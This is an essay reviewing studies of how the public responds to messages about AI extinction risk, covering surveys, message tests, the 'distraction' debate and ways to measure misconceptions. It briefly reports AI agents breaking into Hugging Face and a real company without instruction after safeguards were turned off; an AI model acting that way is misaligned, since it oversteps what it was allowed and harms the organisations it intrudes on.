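People who attend an author talk for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unlikely to be typical. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Almost half said they had heard a great deal about the subject or were experts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the general public would react, and the people hardest to persuade may not have attended.

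Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 took the first survey, 113 took the second, and 89 took both. The 40 who took only the first may have left unconvinced, or may just have skipped the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average increase among all 129 would be about four percentage points instead of six. It would be smaller still if some became less worried.

The study also had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a talk on another subject. Some people may have given higher answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear, although the survey was anonymous. A sceptic such as Arvind Narayanan might have moved the same audience in the opposite direction. Because the second survey came straight after the event, nobody knows whether the change lasted.

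A higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers its version of the question in 2023, the median answer was 5%, so the audience moved further from researchers' opinion. That doesn't prove that Soares misled the audience, because the researchers were guessing too, and AI Impacts didn't ask them to assume that companies would go unimpeded.

### Eighteen messages in competition

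Campaigners often have only a sentence or two to make their case, because few people will listen to an hour on extinction. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages about AI to find out which ones work. There were three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

In October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States answered 15 questions each. For each question, they saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Under this method, called maximum difference scaling, a message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least. The aim was to learn what would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

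Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. In the paper's detailed results, existential risk ranked fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups, although according to its summary the theme did worst "across all demographics".

The scores are only relative. People had to pick the least compelling of each four messages, whether all 18 would persuade them to sign a petition or none would. The test therefore shows that other themes beat extinction, but not that messages about extinction have no effect. It also relied on people's own judgement of what would persuade them, since nobody had to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with political action, because they thought it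 was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the winning theme, may therefore mobilise fewer people than its score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why the extinction argument did poorly. People avoid thinking about their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid progress seem unrealistic. And they engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives, such as a job or a child, than with an unprecedented disaster.

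The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from work on other subjects and did not test them. Their results fit the third reason best. Messages about weapons of mass destruction should also remind people of death, yet they did better than the messages about existential risk.

Other experiments support the idea that a personal connection matters, though they were not about AI risk. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built software that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. Some participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist after cuts to training grants, and others about a cyberattack on satellites. Both groups felt closer to the problem than did people who had read an expert's story on the same subject, by a little over a third of a standard deviation.

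Support for the policy on satellite security rose by about half a standard deviation, but support for the one on science funding rose by much less. Making extinction feel personal might therefore make it feel closer without changing what people want governments to do.

### Mobilising people without informing them

A message that gets people to act can still leave them misinformed. "AI will take your job by Christmas" might get many people to act, although for most people it would be false. Even an accurate message may teach people nothing about AGI risk. A parent who signs a petition after reading about a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide has learned about a real danger, but not about whether a more capable system would resist correction.

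Trippenbach and colleagues care about extinction risk and hope that campaigns on everyday harms will reduce it indirectly. Public pressure over chatbots and children could lead to compulsory safety testing and independent audits, which would also help with more dangerous systems. They admit that this pressure could lead only to age limits for chatbots. Even voters who expect extinction rarely treat AI as a top issue, so the strategy makes sense if the aim is to get AI onto the political agenda, but its success would not show that people had understood extinction risk.

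They also predict that most people will dismiss a message as stark as the title of Soares's book. The Harvard newcomers did not dismiss it, but they had chosen to attend and had heard an hour of discussion. The survey also covered what they believed, not what they would do.

### The objection that extinction is a distraction

Some researchers think the public should hear less about extinction because the story is misleading and distracts from harm AI is already doing. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat of AI.

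Bender had made a similar complaint in 2023 with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, after the Future of Life Institute cited their research in an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's better recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

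The events of 2026 have not changed Bender's or Gebru's mind. In May, Bender said that AI companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In October, Gebru argued in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that companies market faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

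These critics make several claims at once. When they call extinction a misleading story, they take one side of an open debate among researchers. Gebru is right that current systems are unreliable, but unreliable systems can still be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

The critics have a stronger case about responsibility. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". This also applies to the break-in, because OpenAI chose the test and turned off the safeguards. A headline that reports only that an AI "went rogue" leaves out the people who made those decisions.

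### Testing the claim about attention

The easiest claim to test is that warnings about extinction make the public care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

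Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. Asterisks mark changes that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses.

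| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most of the changes in the other three rows are small increases, whereas distraction from immediate harms would have produced clear falls. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which only just missed statistical significance. The third study, which was larger and had each person rate every harm rather than one from each category, found no such fall. In that study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than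 existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But their paper's title overstates the results, which they describe more carefully as no consistent evidence of distraction. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* also goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

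Ratings may also miss the distraction that critics have in mind. A person can rate two dangers 9 out of 10, but newspapers have limited space on the front page and parliaments have limited time. The first two studies also had people rank the risks, which forces a choice, but the published test of distraction relies on ratings. Everyone in the control group had already lived through years of headlines about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured only the effect of five more headlines.

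Internet searches suggest that the risk of extinction from AI had not captured much public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to September 2025, even after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. A present harm seems to have drawn attention to regulation that warnings about the future had not. However, search data is only a rough guide to what people care about, and these figures end before the events of 2026.

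### The parts of the objection that remain

The experiments do not test whether talk of extinction affects governments, funders or universities. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A minister might worry about biased software as much as before and still spend the whole budget on superintelligence research.

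Swoboda and colleagues looked at policy and public debate and found the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to current harms had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. This is useful evidence, but attention to current harms might have grown even more without the discussion of extinction. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar governments or funders that differ mainly in how much they heard about extinction, and such cases are hard to find.

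A survey of the public cannot show whether companies use warnings about extinction to avoid regulation. Evidence of that would have to come from lobbying records, draft laws and how companies respond when a government proposes rules they dislike. Companies could be exploiting the warnings even if the warnings were true.

### Whether explanations correct misconceptions

The Harvard survey and the headline experiments measured how worried people were, and the message test measured what they said would make them act. Few researchers, if any, seem to have tested whether an explanation corrects a specific false belief about AGI risk.

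Many critics blame misunderstandings of AI on language that makes software sound human. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such language on 718 Americans, who read articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the versions used human-like language, such as "how they think", and the other half used neutral phrases, such as "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to most of the views measured, including who is responsible for harm and whether AI is good for society. Journalists may have other reasons to avoid human-like language, but removing it from a single article is unlikely to do much to correct readers' misunderstandings.

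Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result for fear of losing control over AI, the belief closest to AGI risk, was inconclusive. The questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading, which could explain part of that change. Hou and colleagues also don't compare the change in this group with the changes among the other 718 readers. Like the Harvard survey, the experiment shows that a text can change opinions, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

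Studies of other subjects offer better models. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared three approaches to correcting popular myths about education, measuring how strongly people believed the myths before and after. Belief fell less among people who said they were more familiar with AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned some people to read a warning before they talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. It measured whether the warning helped them resist, but doesn't show whether they understood AI any better.

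A study of misconceptions about AGI risk would need statements with clear answers, including some that are true. If every statement were false, people could score well by rejecting everything they heard about AI. It would also have to cover mistakes in both directions, for example with statements like these:

| Statement | Answer in late 2026 | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AI has to become conscious before it can be dangerous | False | The person is looking for the wrong warning sign |
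| People write a chatbot's replies in advance | False | The person may think that AI can't do anything unplanned |
| AI agents have broken into a real company without anyone telling them to | True | The person underestimates what has already happened |
| Most AI researchers think AI will probably cause human extinction | False | The person overestimates researchers' pessimism |
| Hardly any AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously | False | The person underestimates researchers' concern |

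"AGI will arrive by 2030" would not belong on the list, because researchers disagree about it. The answers would also need a date, since the third statement was false until 2026.

The researchers could then randomly assign people to read an explanation, an alarming article without one, or something unrelated of the same length. They should ask people to explain in their own words how AI might become dangerous before showing them any statements, which could give them ideas. A new example would test whether people had understood the explanation or only memorised it. Someone who has understood why consciousness is unnecessary should be able to say how hospital software that feels nothing could harm patients. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether the correction lasted.

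A study would need to measure concern separately from misconceptions, because a good explanation can raise concern in some people and lower it in others. Suppose 100 people who expect computers to wake up and take revenge drop from 9 to 5 on a ten-point scale of concern when they learn that this is not what researchers fear. Another 100, who think chatbots read from a script, rise from 1 to 5 when they learn otherwise. All 200 have lost a misconception, but their average concern is 5 both before and after, so anyone who measured only concern would conclude that the explanation had no effect.
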